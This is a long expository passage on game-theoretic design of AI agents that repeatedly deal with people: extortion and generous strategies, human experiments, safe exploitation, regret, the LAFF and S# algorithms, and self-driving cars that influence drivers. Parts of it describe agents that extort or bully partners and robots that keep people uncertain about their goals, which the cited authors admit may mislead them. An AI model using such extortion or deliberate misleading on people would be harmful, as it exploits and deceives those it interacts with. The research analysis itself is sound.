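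Such a strategy needs to remember only the last encounter, so the designer can specify it with four probabilities of yielding, one for each possible outcome of that encounter. After each encounter, the agent's probability of yielding moves from 1 (if it just yielded) or 0 (if it just pushed) to the probability set for that outcome. The strategy works because the probability always stays between 0 and 1, so these changes must cancel out over a long game. If the designer makes every change proportional to some quantity, that quantity must also average zero.

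The strategy in the next table uses this to fix the partner's average payoff at 2.

| Last encounter | Partner earned | Agent's next probability of yielding | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both yielded | 3 | 2/3 | −1/3 |
| Agent yielded, partner pushed | 5 | 0 | −1 |
| Agent pushed, partner yielded | 0 | 2/3 | +2/3 |
| Both pushed | 1 | 1/3 | +1/3 |

Each change equals 2 minus the partner's payoff, divided by 3. Since the changes average zero, the partner's payoff must average 2 points per encounter. Ueda (2026), in *Performance of Zero-determinant Strategies in Repeated Games without Discounting*, proved a tighter limit. With this strategy, the partner's expected total is always within 3 points of twice the number of encounters. After 100 encounters, the expected total must lie between 197 and 203, even if the partner keeps changing tactics.

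This strategy prevents a bully from gaining anything by pushing, but it also gives the partner no reason to yield, because the partner earns 2 either way. The partner's choice still determines the agent's payoff, which averages 3.67 if the partner always yields and only 0.75 if the partner always pushes. In this respect the strategy resembles an agent in the game of chicken that yields at exactly the point where its partner is indifferent between pushing and yielding.

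Other versions tie the partner's payoff to the agent's. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, write the relation as

s_A − O = χ(s_P − O)

where s_A and s_P are the average payoffs of the agent and the partner. The baseline O can be anything from 1, the payoff when both push, to 3, the payoff when both yield. With χ equal to 1, the two sides earn the same, as they do under tit for tat.

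An *extortionate* strategy sets O at 1 and χ above 1. If χ is 3, the agent gains three points above the baseline for every point the partner gains above it. Press and Dyson give an example that yields with probability 11/13 after both yielded, 1/2 after only the agent yielded, 7/26 after only the partner yielded, and never after both pushed. The partner does best by yielding every time, although most of the benefit goes to the agent.

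A *generous* strategy sets O at 3. If χ is again 3, the agent falls short of 3 by three times as much as its partner. The agent therefore never earns more than its partner, but the partner can reach 3 only if the agent does too.

| Agent's strategy | Agent / partner, if the partner always yields | Agent / partner, if the partner always pushes |
|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 3 / 3 | 1 / 1 |
| Fixes the partner's payoff at 2 | 3.67 / 2 | 0.75 / 2 |
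| Extortionate (χ = 3) | 3.73 / 1.91 | 1 / 1 |
| Generous (χ = 3) | 3 / 3 | 0.69 / 2.23 |

In theory, the extortionate agent earns the most from a self-seeking partner, but it exploits people in the same way that a designer wants to stop people from exploiting the agent. The generous version offers almost as large a reward for yielding (0.77 points, compared with 0.91) and splits the gains equally once the partner cooperates. However, it earns very little from someone who keeps refusing to yield.

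### Whether people give in to extortion

Press and Dyson saw that a partner who understands the agent might refuse to cooperate to make it offer a better deal. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, tested how people respond. Sixty German students each played 60 rounds against a computer, without knowing it was a program. The program used a strongly or mildly extortionate strategy, or a strongly or mildly generous one. Payoffs were 50, 30, 10 and 0 cents.

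The extortionate programs earned more than the people they played against, as the theory guarantees. But people cooperated with them in only 34% of rounds, compared with 68% when playing the generous programs. As a result, the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortionate ones.

People gave up money to resist extortion. Against the strongly extortionate program, someone who cooperated ten percentage points less earned 1.1 cents less per round and reduced the program's earnings by 2.9 cents. In the last ten rounds, a third of those facing extortion refused to cooperate at all, although cooperating would have earned them more. Only one of the 30 people facing a generous program refused.

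Perhaps the people facing extortion hadn't worked out the best response in 60 rounds. Hilbe and colleagues think this explanation is incomplete, because the generous programs were just as complicated and offered similar rewards for cooperating. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2022) reanalyses data from an experiment of this kind and reaches a similar conclusion. A person who yields to a generous program gets the most money and an equal split. Under extortion, the choice that pays best leads to the most unequal outcome, so people who care about fairness have a reason to hold back.

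People withhold cooperation less when they know their partner is a machine. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) paired 256 students in China with the strongly extortionate and strongly generous programs. Half the students knew they were playing a program, and half played 500 rounds instead of 60.

| Condition | Program that earned more |
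|---|---|
| 60 rounds, not told | Generous |
| 500 rounds, not told | Generous |
| 60 rounds, told | No clear difference |
| 500 rounds, told | Extortionate (2.94 against 2.26 per round) |

In the last condition, cooperation with the extortionate program rose from 56% in the first 100 rounds to 76% in the last 100. Wang and colleagues suggest that people do not demand fairness from a machine and that they need time to learn how a randomising strategy responds. This condition is the most similar to encounters with a driverless fleet or a firm's bargaining program, because people know they are dealing with a machine and meet it many times.

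The result may tempt a firm to use extortion, but the two sides together earned less with it than with generosity. The linear relations imply that people averaged about 1.65 points against the extortionate program and 2.75 against the generous one, for a combined reward of about 4.6 with extortion and 5.0 with generosity. The students also had no way to leave, whereas a customer can go to another firm and a driver can complain to a regulator.

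People use extortion when circumstances favour it. In an experiment with pairs of students, Becks and Milinski (2019, *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*) offered some players a €10 bonus for earning at least 10% more than their partner. Without the bonus, people cooperated 55% of the time and many played generously. With it, cooperation fell to 35%, and some players adopted extortion and kept to it when their partners resisted. These players earned less from the game itself than generous players did, and only the bonus made extortion worthwhile. A designer who trains an agent to finish ahead of its partner, rather than to earn a lot, could accidentally create the same incentive.

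Power over the partner has a similar effect. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski (2016) let one player in each group replace an uncooperative partner every ten rounds. Thirteen of the 29 players with this power became extortioners, compared with one of 17 in similar groups without it. The extortioners averaged 27.1 cents per interaction, while the others with this power averaged 22.1. A platform that can drop its customers more easily than they can leave is in much the same position.

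A visible record of past behavior also helps. D'Arcangelo and colleagues had people play a related game with a new partner in each round. Some saw only what their partner had done in the previous round, while others saw how often that partner had cooperated so far. When people saw only the previous move, nobody earned more than the mutual-cooperation payoff. When they saw the cooperation rate, 34% of players earned more if they chose a move every round, and 59% did if they chose a fixed cooperation rate in advance. Someone who sees only the last move cannot tell whether an uncooperative move is part of a steady pattern or the start of something worse. Drivers encounter a fleet's cars repeatedly, so the fleet can also build such a record.

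### Strategies that cannot be outscored

A designer worried about exploitation might ask for an agent that never earns less than its partner. Ueda (2025), in *Unbeatable imitation of a friend*, calls a strategy *unbeatable* if its long-run average payoff is at least as high as the partner's, whatever the partner does. In the prisoner's dilemma, tit for tat and grim trigger are both unbeatable. Tit for tat answers every defection with a defection, so the partner can be at most one unanswered defection ahead, which is worth 5 points however long the game lasts.

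Unbeatable strategies also exist in some games with many players. Ueda (2023), in *Unexploitable games and unbeatable strategies*, proved this for a class of games that includes the standard public goods game, where people decide how much to pay into a common pot. There, a player can avoid being outscored if they copy the last round's top earner whenever that person earned more than they did. Copying someone in a separate game rarely gives the same guarantee. Ueda showed in the 2025 paper that copying a player in the same role in another game is unbeatable only if the payoff of each move does not depend on what the others do. A car that copied a car at another junction would not be protected, because its payoff depends on the drivers in front of it.

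An agent can avoid being outscored and still earn little. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that always defects is never outscored, but it earns 1 point per encounter against tit for tat, while an agent that always cooperates earns 3. Two extortioners also earn only 1 each against each other. The generous strategy never outscores anyone, yet it earned the most in the 2014 experiment. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, ran 195 strategies through thousands of computer tournaments and found none that did well in all of them, so a designer also has to consider who the agent's partners will be.

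Chen and Fu also showed that extortion is unbeatable only if two players earn more in total when one pushes and the other yields than when both push. The usual payoffs meet this condition (5 + 0 is more than 1 + 1). If the lone yielder instead loses a lot, an extortioner can earn less than its partner.

They also identified *unbending* strategies, against which an extortioner earns less the more unequal a share it demands, so its best choice is an equal split. The generous strategies belong to this group, which makes them useful to an agent that may meet an extortioner. Against the generous strategy in the table above, nobody can average more than 3, and an opponent averages 3 only if the agent does too.

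### What punishment costs

In a prisoner's dilemma, pushing back lowers the agent's payoff only in later encounters, if the partner retaliates. In chicken, it lowers the agent's payoff immediately and can also endanger people, as in Zhang and colleagues' stop-sign case.

Delaying the other person is a safer punishment, but it delays the agent too. The car on the bridge also lost 18 seconds, which would have cost it about nine of its 13 cents under the participants' pay scheme. A taxi that did this would also delay its passenger and any traffic behind it. The designer has to include those losses in the agent's reward, or the optimisation won't account for them.

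Punishment also hits people who meant no harm. A driver may misjudge who has the right of way, or the car's sensors may mistake a hesitation for a push. People seem to make some allowance for this, or at least are reluctant to punish. Anwar and Georgalos found that participants in a repeated prisoner's dilemma kept their promises to cooperate but carried out their threats only about half the time. A program can carry out every threat, which makes its threats more believable but also means it punishes more people by mistake. A warning before the first punishment, such as the car's horn, would let someone who had made a mistake correct it.

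The agent has to know whom it is dealing with. *The Art of War* (2015) cites earlier work showing that zero-determinant strategies are generally unstable in evolving populations but can be effective if players can identify their opponents. A bargaining program can identify people by their customer accounts. A self-driving car would have to read number plates and share a record of drivers' behaviour across its fleet. That raises privacy problems, and a car that confused two drivers would punish the wrong one.

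If the agent yields to strangers, failing to recognise someone has the same effect on incentives as forgiving them. With the payoffs used here, the probability that a push is punished must be at least 2/(3δ) to deter pushing, which is about 70% for a regular partner with a δ of 0.95. A car that recognises 80% of returning drivers could therefore forgive only about 12% of the pushes it remembers.

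## Learning about a partner while limiting losses

Whether an agent should forgive a push, punish it or put up with it depends on who is pushing, which the agent cannot know at first. The driver may be an exploiter who has learned that the car gives way, a stubborn person who pushes against everyone, or a considerate person who pushed once by mistake. The agent can tell them apart only by dealing with them, and it may lose a lot while it finds out. Researchers limit these losses by guaranteeing the agent a minimum payoff, or by bounding how far it falls short of what it could have earned with that partner.

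### Calculating the guaranteed payoff

In chicken, an agent secures its guaranteed payoff by always yielding. In many other games, it has to choose randomly among its moves. For example, a delivery robot might be able to take the left or the right corridor, while someone who enjoys delaying it can block either corridor or neither.

| Robot's reward | Person blocks left | Person blocks right | Person blocks neither |
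|---|---|---|---|
| Robot goes left | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| Robot goes right | 6 | 4 | 6 |

Always going right guarantees the robot at least 4 points. If it instead goes left with probability x, it averages 6 − 5x when the person blocks the left corridor, 4 + 5x when they block the right and 6 + 3x when they block neither. Going left more often helps against someone who blocks the right corridor and hurts against someone who blocks the left, so the worst average is highest when those two averages are equal, at x = 1/5. The robot then averages 5 whichever corridor the person blocks. For larger games, linear programming can find the best mixture.

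### Risking only what the agent has won

If the person has mostly blocked the right corridor, the robot could earn more by always going left, but it would get only 1 point if the person switched. McCracken and Bowling's *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games* limits this risk with *ε-safe* strategies, whose average payoff is never more than ε below the guaranteed payoff, whatever the partner does.

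Ganzfried and Sandholm let ε grow with the agent's winnings. They call this *safe opponent exploitation*, meaning that the agent takes advantage of its partner's mistakes. One of their rules, which Roman, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Accumulating Risk Capital Through Investing in Cooperation*, build on, works like this:

1. The agent starts with a budget of zero and plays the mixture that secures the guaranteed payoff.
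2. After each encounter, it works out what its mixture earns on average against the move the partner actually made. It adds the excess over the guaranteed payoff to the budget, or subtracts the shortfall. Using the average prevents the agent from counting good luck as winnings.
3. In the next encounter, it predicts the partner's behaviour and plays the best response among the mixtures whose worst average is within the budget.

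Suppose the person blocks neither corridor the first time. The robot's mixture averages 6.6 against that move, so the budget rises to 1.6 and the robot can go left up to 52% of the time. If the person then blocks the left corridor, the robot averages 3.4. Its budget falls back to zero, but it has still averaged 5 over the two encounters. If the person blocks the right corridor instead, the budget doubles to 3.2 and the robot can go left 84% of the time.

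The robot could take a risk only because the person made a move that gave it more than the guaranteed payoff. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (2023) describes such "gifts" as central to Ganzfried and Sandholm's algorithms. Someone who always blocks the right corridor is predictable and easy to beat, but the safe mixture averages exactly 5 against them, so the budget never grows. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) continues research on the method in games small enough for a computer to calculate the worst case exactly, and adjusts the agent's policy between repeated hands.

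### Why the method is too cautious when both sides can gain

Ganzfried and Sandholm's method is for zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In a prisoner's dilemma, where both can gain, it can prevent cooperation from starting. With the payoffs used earlier (5, 3, 1 and 0), the agent guarantees itself 1 by always pushing. If it yields, it could get 0, so an agent with no budget has to push. This does little harm against tit for tat, because the partner's opening yield gives the agent a budget of 4, which lets it risk yielding. But two agents using this method will push against each other forever.

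Roman and colleagues therefore want the agent to be ε-safe and to do well with partners who cooperate more when it cooperates. No agent can fully achieve both objectives, because complete safety requires never yielding and the best result with such partners requires always yielding. The conflict fades over a long series of encounters, however, because the agent can reinvest its gains from cooperation.

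The budget can grow fast. Suppose two agents start with 0.01 points each and yield as often as their budgets allow. If both yield with probability a, each earns an average of 3a − a² points more than the guaranteed payoff. They yield 1% of the time in the first encounter, then 4%, 16% and 61%, and always from the fifth encounter on.

This calculation assumes that each agent knows how likely the other was to yield. If an agent sees only moves, then 99% of the time it would see a push in the first encounter, subtract the 0.01 and have nothing left to risk. Even so, Roman and colleagues found some benefit in simulations with agents trained by their algorithm, ARCTIC. As the budget grows, ARCTIC gives more weight to the belief that the partner will reciprocate. In 100 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, two agents that always yielded would earn 75 each, and two that always pushed would earn 25 each.

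| Agent | Score with a copy of itself | Score with a cooperative agent | Score with a hostile agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning agent | 25.0 | 70.3 | 25.0 |
| Cooperative agent | 55.2 | 55.2 | 9.9 |
| ARCTIC, no starting budget | 34.1 | 57.8 | 24.8 |
| ARCTIC, full starting budget | 45.4 | 56.2 | 24.6 |

When ARCTIC started with a budget, it scored only 0.2 points less against the hostile agent and 11 points more with a copy of itself. That seems a good trade-off, though two copies still scored well below 75. In *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games*, Damer and Gini let the designer set a safety margin for the losses the agent may risk if its prediction is wrong.

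A guaranteed minimum payoff is still a poor defence against exploitation. Roman and colleagues acknowledge that a partner could push ARCTIC into accepting less than its fair share, as long as ARCTIC gets more than the guaranteed payoff. In the game of chicken, an agent that always yields to a bully gets exactly its guaranteed payoff, so it meets this standard while being exploited. The designer also needs a standard for what the agent should have earned.

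### Regret, and why the ordinary kind misleads

*Regret* is the difference between a benchmark and what the agent earned. If the benchmark is μ points per encounter, regret after T encounters is Tμ minus the agent's total. An algorithm learns successfully if its regret is *sublinear*, meaning the average shortfall per encounter shrinks towards zero. If regret is *linear*, the agent keeps falling short of the benchmark at a steady rate.

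An agent's score is usually compared with what the best single move, repeated every round, would have earned if the partner's moves had stayed the same. The shortfall, called *external regret*, is misleading when the partner reacts to the agent. Suppose an agent and a tit-for-tat partner both yield in all 100 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, earning the agent 300 points. Pushing every round would have earned 500 if the partner had still yielded every time, so the agent's external regret is 200. But pushing every round would have earned only 104, because a tit-for-tat partner would have pushed back from the second round on.

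In chicken, the error is the opposite. An agent that yields 100 times to someone who always pushes has no external regret, because pushing back each time would have earned it nothing. This calculation leaves out the possibility that the person pushed only because the agent kept yielding.

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, algorithms that minimise external regret learn to defect, even though mutual cooperation would earn them more. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, point out that two such algorithms earn a third of what two tit-for-tat players earn. Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2017), in *Cooperating with Machines*, compared 25 algorithms across 144 types of two-player game, and those that minimise regret did poorly, although champion poker programs also work by minimising regret.

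### An algorithm that tests for exploitation

DiGiovanni and Tewari (2021), in *Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games*, use a different benchmark for each kind of partner. In their example, a game of chicken, each player gets 0.5 if both yield and nothing if both push. If only one pushes, that player gets 1 and the other gets 0.25. Each player can therefore guarantee 0.25 by yielding. Their *fair value* makes the smaller of the two players' gains over their guaranteed payoffs as large as possible. Here it is 0.625 each, which the players average by taking turns to push.

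| Kind of partner | Behaviour | Benchmark for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded memory | Follows a fixed rule based on the last few encounters | The most anyone could earn against that rule |
| Follower | Learns the best response to the agent's habits | The fair value (0.625) if the partner insists on fairness, or else the most the agent can enforce (1) |
| Adversarial | May do anything | The guaranteed payoff (0.25) |

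Their algorithm, LAFF (Lead and Follow Fairly), tries sub-strategies in order, starting with the one that has the most ambitious target. It uses each one for a long block of encounters. If the average reward falls below the target by more than bad luck could plausibly explain, LAFF moves to the next sub-strategy.

| Sub-strategy | Target in chicken |
|---|---|
| Follow: learn the best response to the partner | 1 |
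| Bully: push for the best deal the partner will accept | 1 |
| Follow | 0.625 |
| Lead fairly: propose taking turns and punish deviations | 0.625 |
| Follow | 0.25 |
| Play safe: secure the guaranteed payoff | None, since it is the last |

Following makes a learning agent exploitable, because the best response to a committed bully is to give in. LAFF therefore checks several times within each block whether its average earnings from following meet a fairness threshold set by the designer, allowing for chance and for earnings lost while learning. If the average is too low, LAFF leads fairly whenever the list calls for following. When LAFF is playing safe, it starts to lead fairly if the partner's earnings are suspiciously high.

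While leading fairly, LAFF uses a public random signal to decide whose turn it is to push. If the partner has recently broken the pattern, LAFF plays the move that holds down the partner's payoff, for just long enough to make deviating unprofitable. In this game of chicken, LAFF needs no extra punishment, because someone who pushes on every turn gets 1 half the time and nothing the other half, and that average of 0.5 is less than the fair value. But LAFF averages only 0.125 against that person, half of what it would get by always yielding, and both sides push in half of their encounters, which could be very dangerous on a road.

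DiGiovanni and Tewari prove that, with high probability, LAFF's regret over T encounters grows no faster than about T^(2/3) against all three kinds of partner, apart from those it has to treat as exploiters. The bound on its average shortfall per encounter roughly halves each time the number of encounters grows eightfold. They also prove that someone who bullies LAFF with a fixed rule cannot average more than the fair value in the long run, provided LAFF can enforce a fair outcome in that game.

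In simulations over 11 games, a bullying program averaged 0.86 against S++, the learning algorithm from the 2019 experiment on hidden bots, but only 0.61 against LAFF. Another copy of LAFF scored 0.77 against LAFF, so bullying it was less effective than playing as LAFF does. However, each game lasted 200,000 rounds, which would take a commuter who met the same fleet twice a day more than 270 years. Even over that many rounds, LAFF's regret grew steadily in three games against some partners that were not exploiting it. DiGiovanni and Tewari did not test LAFF with people.

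LAFF also bullies partners who let it. That suits a program competing against other algorithms, but a car that used LAFF would bully every driver who gave way. A designer who wants to prevent exploitation in both directions could remove the bullying step and start with the fair target. The agent would then earn less from accommodating people.

### Experiments with S++ and S#

S++ learns fast enough to use with people. It begins with a set of *experts*, which are complete strategies for the game. Some lead, by insisting on a particular outcome and punishing deviations, and others follow. S++ calculates the highest average payoff that each expert could achieve, and considers only the experts that could reach its current *aspiration level*, α. It picks one, follows it for m rounds, and then updates the aspiration level using R, its average payoff over those rounds:

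new α = λ^m · α + (1 − λ^m) · R

The learning rate λ is between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.95 and S++ starts out aspiring to 3 points per round but someone keeps it at 1, its aspiration falls to 2.2 after ten rounds and 1.4 after thirty. It then considers strategies it would have rejected at the start, including giving in. In simulations by Crandall and colleagues, S++ was the only one of 25 algorithms to rank near the top on every measure, but it learned to accept being bullied by a program that never gave way.

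Ishowo-Oloko, Crandall and colleagues tested the learning algorithm S++ with 58 people, almost all graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, in *Learning in Repeated Games* (2014). Each person played four games, including chicken and the prisoner's dilemma, against another person, S++, an older learning algorithm and a program similar to tit for tat. Games lasted 50 to 57 rounds, and nobody knew who their partner was. Overall, S++ earned about as much from people as people earned from each other, and more than the older algorithm did.

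Two copies of S++ did better together than two people in every game except chicken. In chicken, each copy spent the early rounds trying to make the other yield, and sometimes they had not settled on yielding after 50 rounds. A self-driving car should not explore this way, though it is harmless when only points are at stake.

People often failed to cooperate with each other, so performing as well as they did was not a high standard. Crandall and colleagues suspected that S++ was held back by its inability to communicate, so they developed S#, which also uses *cheap talk*, non-binding messages that have no direct effect on payoffs. S# can describe its plans in words because each expert follows a simple plan. Its messages can propose an outcome, threaten punishment or express anger and give the reason for it. S# also favors experts that fit its partner's latest proposal.

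Crandall and colleagues ran three studies with 220 people, who played 472 games. In the last study, 66 people played chicken, the prisoner's dilemma and a game that rewards taking turns. They could send only messages from the fixed list that S# used. Without messages, neither pairs of people nor people paired with S# cooperated often. Messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation for both kinds of pair. S# sent more threats and angry messages than people, who sent more praise.

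Two copies of S# cooperated much more than two people did. Many people broke their promises or stopped cooperating when cooperation was going well, which nearly always lowered their earnings. S# usually did what it said it would. This suggests that an agent's messages are useful only if they reflect its actual plans. A designer can arrange this more easily for S# than for a system whose decisions can't be described simply.

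The interface hid which players were machines, and many participants could not tell. In the 2019 experiment, people responded less well to a machine's moves when they knew it was a machine, and the same may be true of its threats and promises. *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation* later used S# in a visible robot, but in only one game. *Cooperating with machines*, the published version of the S# research, leaves to future work games with more than two players, hidden information or changing payoffs, all of which are features of traffic. Cars also have few ways to signal, though a light that means "you go, then me" might be enough for taking turns.

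### Choosing a detection threshold

An agent that responds to exploitation has to decide how much evidence it needs. Suppose considerate people push by mistake in 10% of encounters and exploiters push in half. After every ten encounters with the same person, the agent counts the pushes and punishes the person if there were too many. Under the first set of payoffs for the game of chicken, a yielding agent loses 2 points each time the other person pushes, so in every ten encounters it loses an average of 8 more points to an exploiter than to a considerate person.

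| Pushes out of ten that trigger punishment | Considerate people wrongly punished, per check | Wrongly punished at least once in 200 encounters | Average extra loss to an exploiter before punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.0% | 77% | 8.5 |
| 4 | 1.3% | 23% | 9.7 |
| 5 | 0.16% | 3.2% | 12.8 |
| 6 | 0.015% | 0.3% | 21.2 |

The best threshold depends on how common exploiters are and how much harm a wrongful punishment does. If 20 people in 100 are exploiters, a threshold of five gives the lowest total loss over 200 encounters as long as the harm from wrongly punishing someone is between about 4 and 72 points. If the harm is smaller, the agent should punish sooner, and if it is larger, the agent should wait for more evidence. Tit for tat can respond to a single push because its punishment is brief, so a false alarm does little harm. In driving, the designer would also have to count the physical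 risk from exploiters before the agent detects them and from the punishments themselves.

A self-seeking partner who works out the threshold can push four times in every ten encounters without being punished, and the agent loses 6 extra points each time. Using a longer record limits this exploitation. If the agent checks after 100 encounters and punishes 20 or more pushes, it wrongly punishes a considerate person about 0.2% of the time, and a careful exploiter can push only 19% of the time without being punished. But against an exploiter who doesn't try to hide, the agent will lose 80 extra points before the first check.

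*Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) compares this kind of batch test with one that updates after every encounter. A simple version of the second test starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by 5 after each push, because an exploiter is five times as likely to push as a considerate person, and by 5/9 after each yield. If the agent punishes when the score reaches 100, the chance that it will ever wrongly punish a given considerate person is at most 1%. On average, the test takes about ten encounters to detect an exploiter who pushes half the time.

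People can manipulate the continuous test, although it looks better on both counts. Someone who yields 50 times lowers the score enough to push 21 times in a row without reaching 100. Capitaine and colleagues prove that their continuous test deters only partners who deviate at a constant rate. Their batch test deters any pattern of deviation, but its false alarms accumulate over time, as they do in the table. Punishment in their model is also permanent, which makes a false alarm especially harmful. An agent could run both tests and punish briefly when either raises an alarm, but it would get the false alarms of both.

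### Partners that no algorithm can learn to handle

Some mistakes are unavoidable because the agent's own moves change how the partner behaves. DiGiovanni and Tewari give an example from earlier research, in which the partner in a prisoner's dilemma either always yields or plays grim trigger, which means yielding until the agent pushes and never again after that. The agent cannot tell the two apart without pushing. Pushing early loses it about 2 points per encounter from then on against grim trigger, while waiting gives up 2 points per encounter against the partner who always yields. Whatever the agent does, it loses at least about 1 point per encounter against one of them.

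A designer who does not want to take advantage of accommodating people can ignore this case and have the agent keep yielding. A distrustful person who will cooperate only after the agent has yielded ten times in a row is harder to deal with, because until then the agent cannot tell that person from an exploiter. If the agent gives up after five encounters, it never gains the person's cooperation. Yielding ten times would gain it, but would also let every exploiter take advantage of the agent ten times, and might still not be enough for the next distrustful person, who might need twenty.

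Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, prove that no learning algorithm can reliably learn to cooperate with every possible adaptive partner, even if each partner would cooperate with some fixed strategy. A designer therefore cannot promise that an agent will learn to cooperate with every partner. But the result covers all conceivable partners, including very strange ones, so an agent may still do well with the people it actually meets.

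Liu and colleagues look for conditions that make learning possible. They define *repeated policy regret*, which compares the agent's earnings with what another strategy would have earned, given how the partner would have reacted to it. By this measure, two tit-for-tat players who keep yielding are doing well. They prove that regret can still grow linearly with the number of rounds unless the partner's memory is imperfect, so that events long past have little effect on what the partner does now. A partner who never forgives a push does not meet this condition.

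The guarantees for practical algorithms need stronger assumptions. For two players, one algorithm assumes that history changes the probability of any move by a factor of at most 8/7. Someone who yields 80% of the time after good treatment would then have to yield at least 77% of the time after bad treatment, so they could reciprocate only weakly. Another algorithm allows much stronger reactions, but assumes that partners change their strategies slowly and sometimes move at random. The number of encounters it needs also grows with the fourth power of the accuracy required, so halving the permitted shortfall takes about 16 times as many.

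These assumptions exclude many of the people a designer worries about, such as a driver who hears that the cars always stop and suddenly changes behaviour. The designer therefore has to choose which partners the agent must handle well, and can use the repeated game or simulator test run before deployment to find out which kinds are common.

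## Keeping an effect on people who learn the agent's habits

When a driver meets the same fleet of cars every day, the driver and the cars learn about each other. A move that makes the driver yield at first may therefore stop working, even if the car repeats it exactly.

### How the effect wears off

Sagheb, Mun and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, measured this in a driving simulator. Their autonomous car tried to slow people down, typically by moving into their lane. It treated each encounter as a new Stackelberg game, with itself as the leader. The car's reward was lower the faster the person drove, and a collision reduced its reward further. People earned points for speed and lost many for a crash.

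Each participant met the car 12 times on a highway, 12 times at an intersection and 12 times at a roundabout. Forty-five took part online, where they watched the start of each encounter and chose whether to yield or pass. By the last encounter they passed more often on the highway and at the intersection, but at the roundabout they had rarely yielded from the start.

Another ten people drove with a steering wheel and pedals, and in all three settings they got further along the road in their last encounter than in their first. The published test statistics imply that the average gain was about 0.8 times its standard deviation across people on the highway, 1.0 times at the intersection and 1.8 times at the roundabout. These effects are large, but ten people are too few to estimate their size precisely. The drivers had practised alone until they reached expert scores, so they were probably learning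 about the car rather than the controls. A commuter could encounter such a car a dozen times in a week.

### Planning for a person who changes

The car lost its effect on people because its model of them stayed the same. The first table for the game of chicken shows how much a better model helps. Suppose a person pushes if the agent pushed in both of the last two encounters, and otherwise yields.

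| Agent | Moves | Agent's average | Person's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes the person always yields | Push every time | 0 | 0 |
| Predicts the next move correctly but looks no further | Push, push, yield, and repeat | 3.67 | 2.33 |
| Plans several encounters ahead | Push, yield, and repeat | 4 | 2 |

The last agent gives up 2 points in every second encounter to avoid using up the person's patience.

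A real agent has to work out the person's rule from their behaviour. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, which Sagheb's group published in 2025, represents the person by two hidden quantities. The first, z, is their current strategy, such as driving defensively or aggressively. The second, φ, is the rule by which that strategy changes, such as "slow down after the car cuts in". With s for the positions and speeds of both cars, the model is:

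- person's action = π(s, z)
- next z = g(s, both sides' actions, z, φ)
- next φ = h(s, both sides' actions, φ)

The last line lets the rule itself change. After enough cut-ins, "slow down" may become "speed up and block the car".

The car plans with this model by solving a *mixed-observability Markov decision process*, or MOMDP. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the agent sees the complete state of the world, and the chances of each next state depend only on the present state and the agent's action. A program can then look for the actions with the highest expected total reward. If the state is hidden, the agent keeps a *belief*, a probability for each possible state, and updates it after every observation. Ong, Png and colleagues describe the mixed version in *Planning under Uncertainty for Robotic Tasks with Mixed Observability*, for problems where the agent can see part of the state.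 The car can see s, so it needs beliefs only about z and φ.

For example, suppose a car assigns equal probability to two types of driver. A patient driver pushes 10% of the time whatever happens. An impatient driver loses patience after the car pushes twice in a row, and then pushes 80% of the time. If the car pushes twice and the driver then pushes, the probability that the driver is the impatient type rises from 50% to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1), or 89%. The car can't find out which type the driver is without pushing twice, so a MOMDP planner weighs the value of this information against what the car might lose by doing so.

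The number of possible futures grows so fast that exact solutions are rarely practical. Sagheb's group used a solver that samples some of them.

### Older methods as simplifications

The framework reduces to the older leader-follower method if the designer assumes that people can foresee the car's planned moves and respond in the best way. The person's strategy is then a response to the car's own plan, so it is not hidden from the car. The designer also drops φ, so the model no longer includes changes in how people respond.

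Latent-strategy methods, such as the one in *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction* (2020), keep the hidden strategy and learn how it changes between encounters, but they hold φ constant. Sagheb and colleagues show that these methods also amount to treating the best guess about the person as certain and assuming that everything hidden will be revealed at the next step. A car that assumes this has no reason to test other drivers. It can learn that a driver slows down after a cut-in, but it has to start learning again when the driver's rule changes.

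Planning for how people adapt predates the framework. The robot in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) tracks whether its human teammate has learned the payoffs of each of the robot's moves. This model accounts for people becoming better informed, but not for people losing patience.

In simulations of 100 encounters, the MOMDP planner slowed the simulated drivers down more than the leader-follower car did and had fewer collisions. The drivers became assertive if the car had cut in during more than three of the last six encounters, and cautious again after a crash. The planner's model already included both kinds of driver. A designer has no such list of driver types for real people, so the simulations probably overstate how well the method works.

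### Keeping people uncertain

A full MOMDP can be too slow for a robot that has to react at once. The *one-step* version looks only at how the person's beliefs will change after the robot's next move. Here φ stands for what the person thinks the robot is trying to achieve, and the robot maximises

task reward + λ · H(next φ)

H is the *entropy* of the person's belief, a measure of uncertainty, and the designer chooses its weight λ. If the person thinks there are two possibilities, with probabilities b and 1 − b, then

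H = −b log₂ b − (1 − b) log₂(1 − b)

This measure of uncertainty is 0 for someone who is certain, 0.47 for someone who is 90% sure and 1 for someone who thinks both possibilities are equally likely. In the 2022 version, the robot keeps people unsure whether it is trying to avoid a collision. Sagheb and colleagues acknowledge that such robots may "mislead" people.

The designer should aim to set people's expectation of how often the agent yields at a particular level, which need not be the most uncertain one. Someone who thinks the agent equally likely to yield or push will push if the indifference point is one third, as in the first chicken table, but yield if it is 74%, as in Zhang and colleagues' stop-sign case.

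### The drone study

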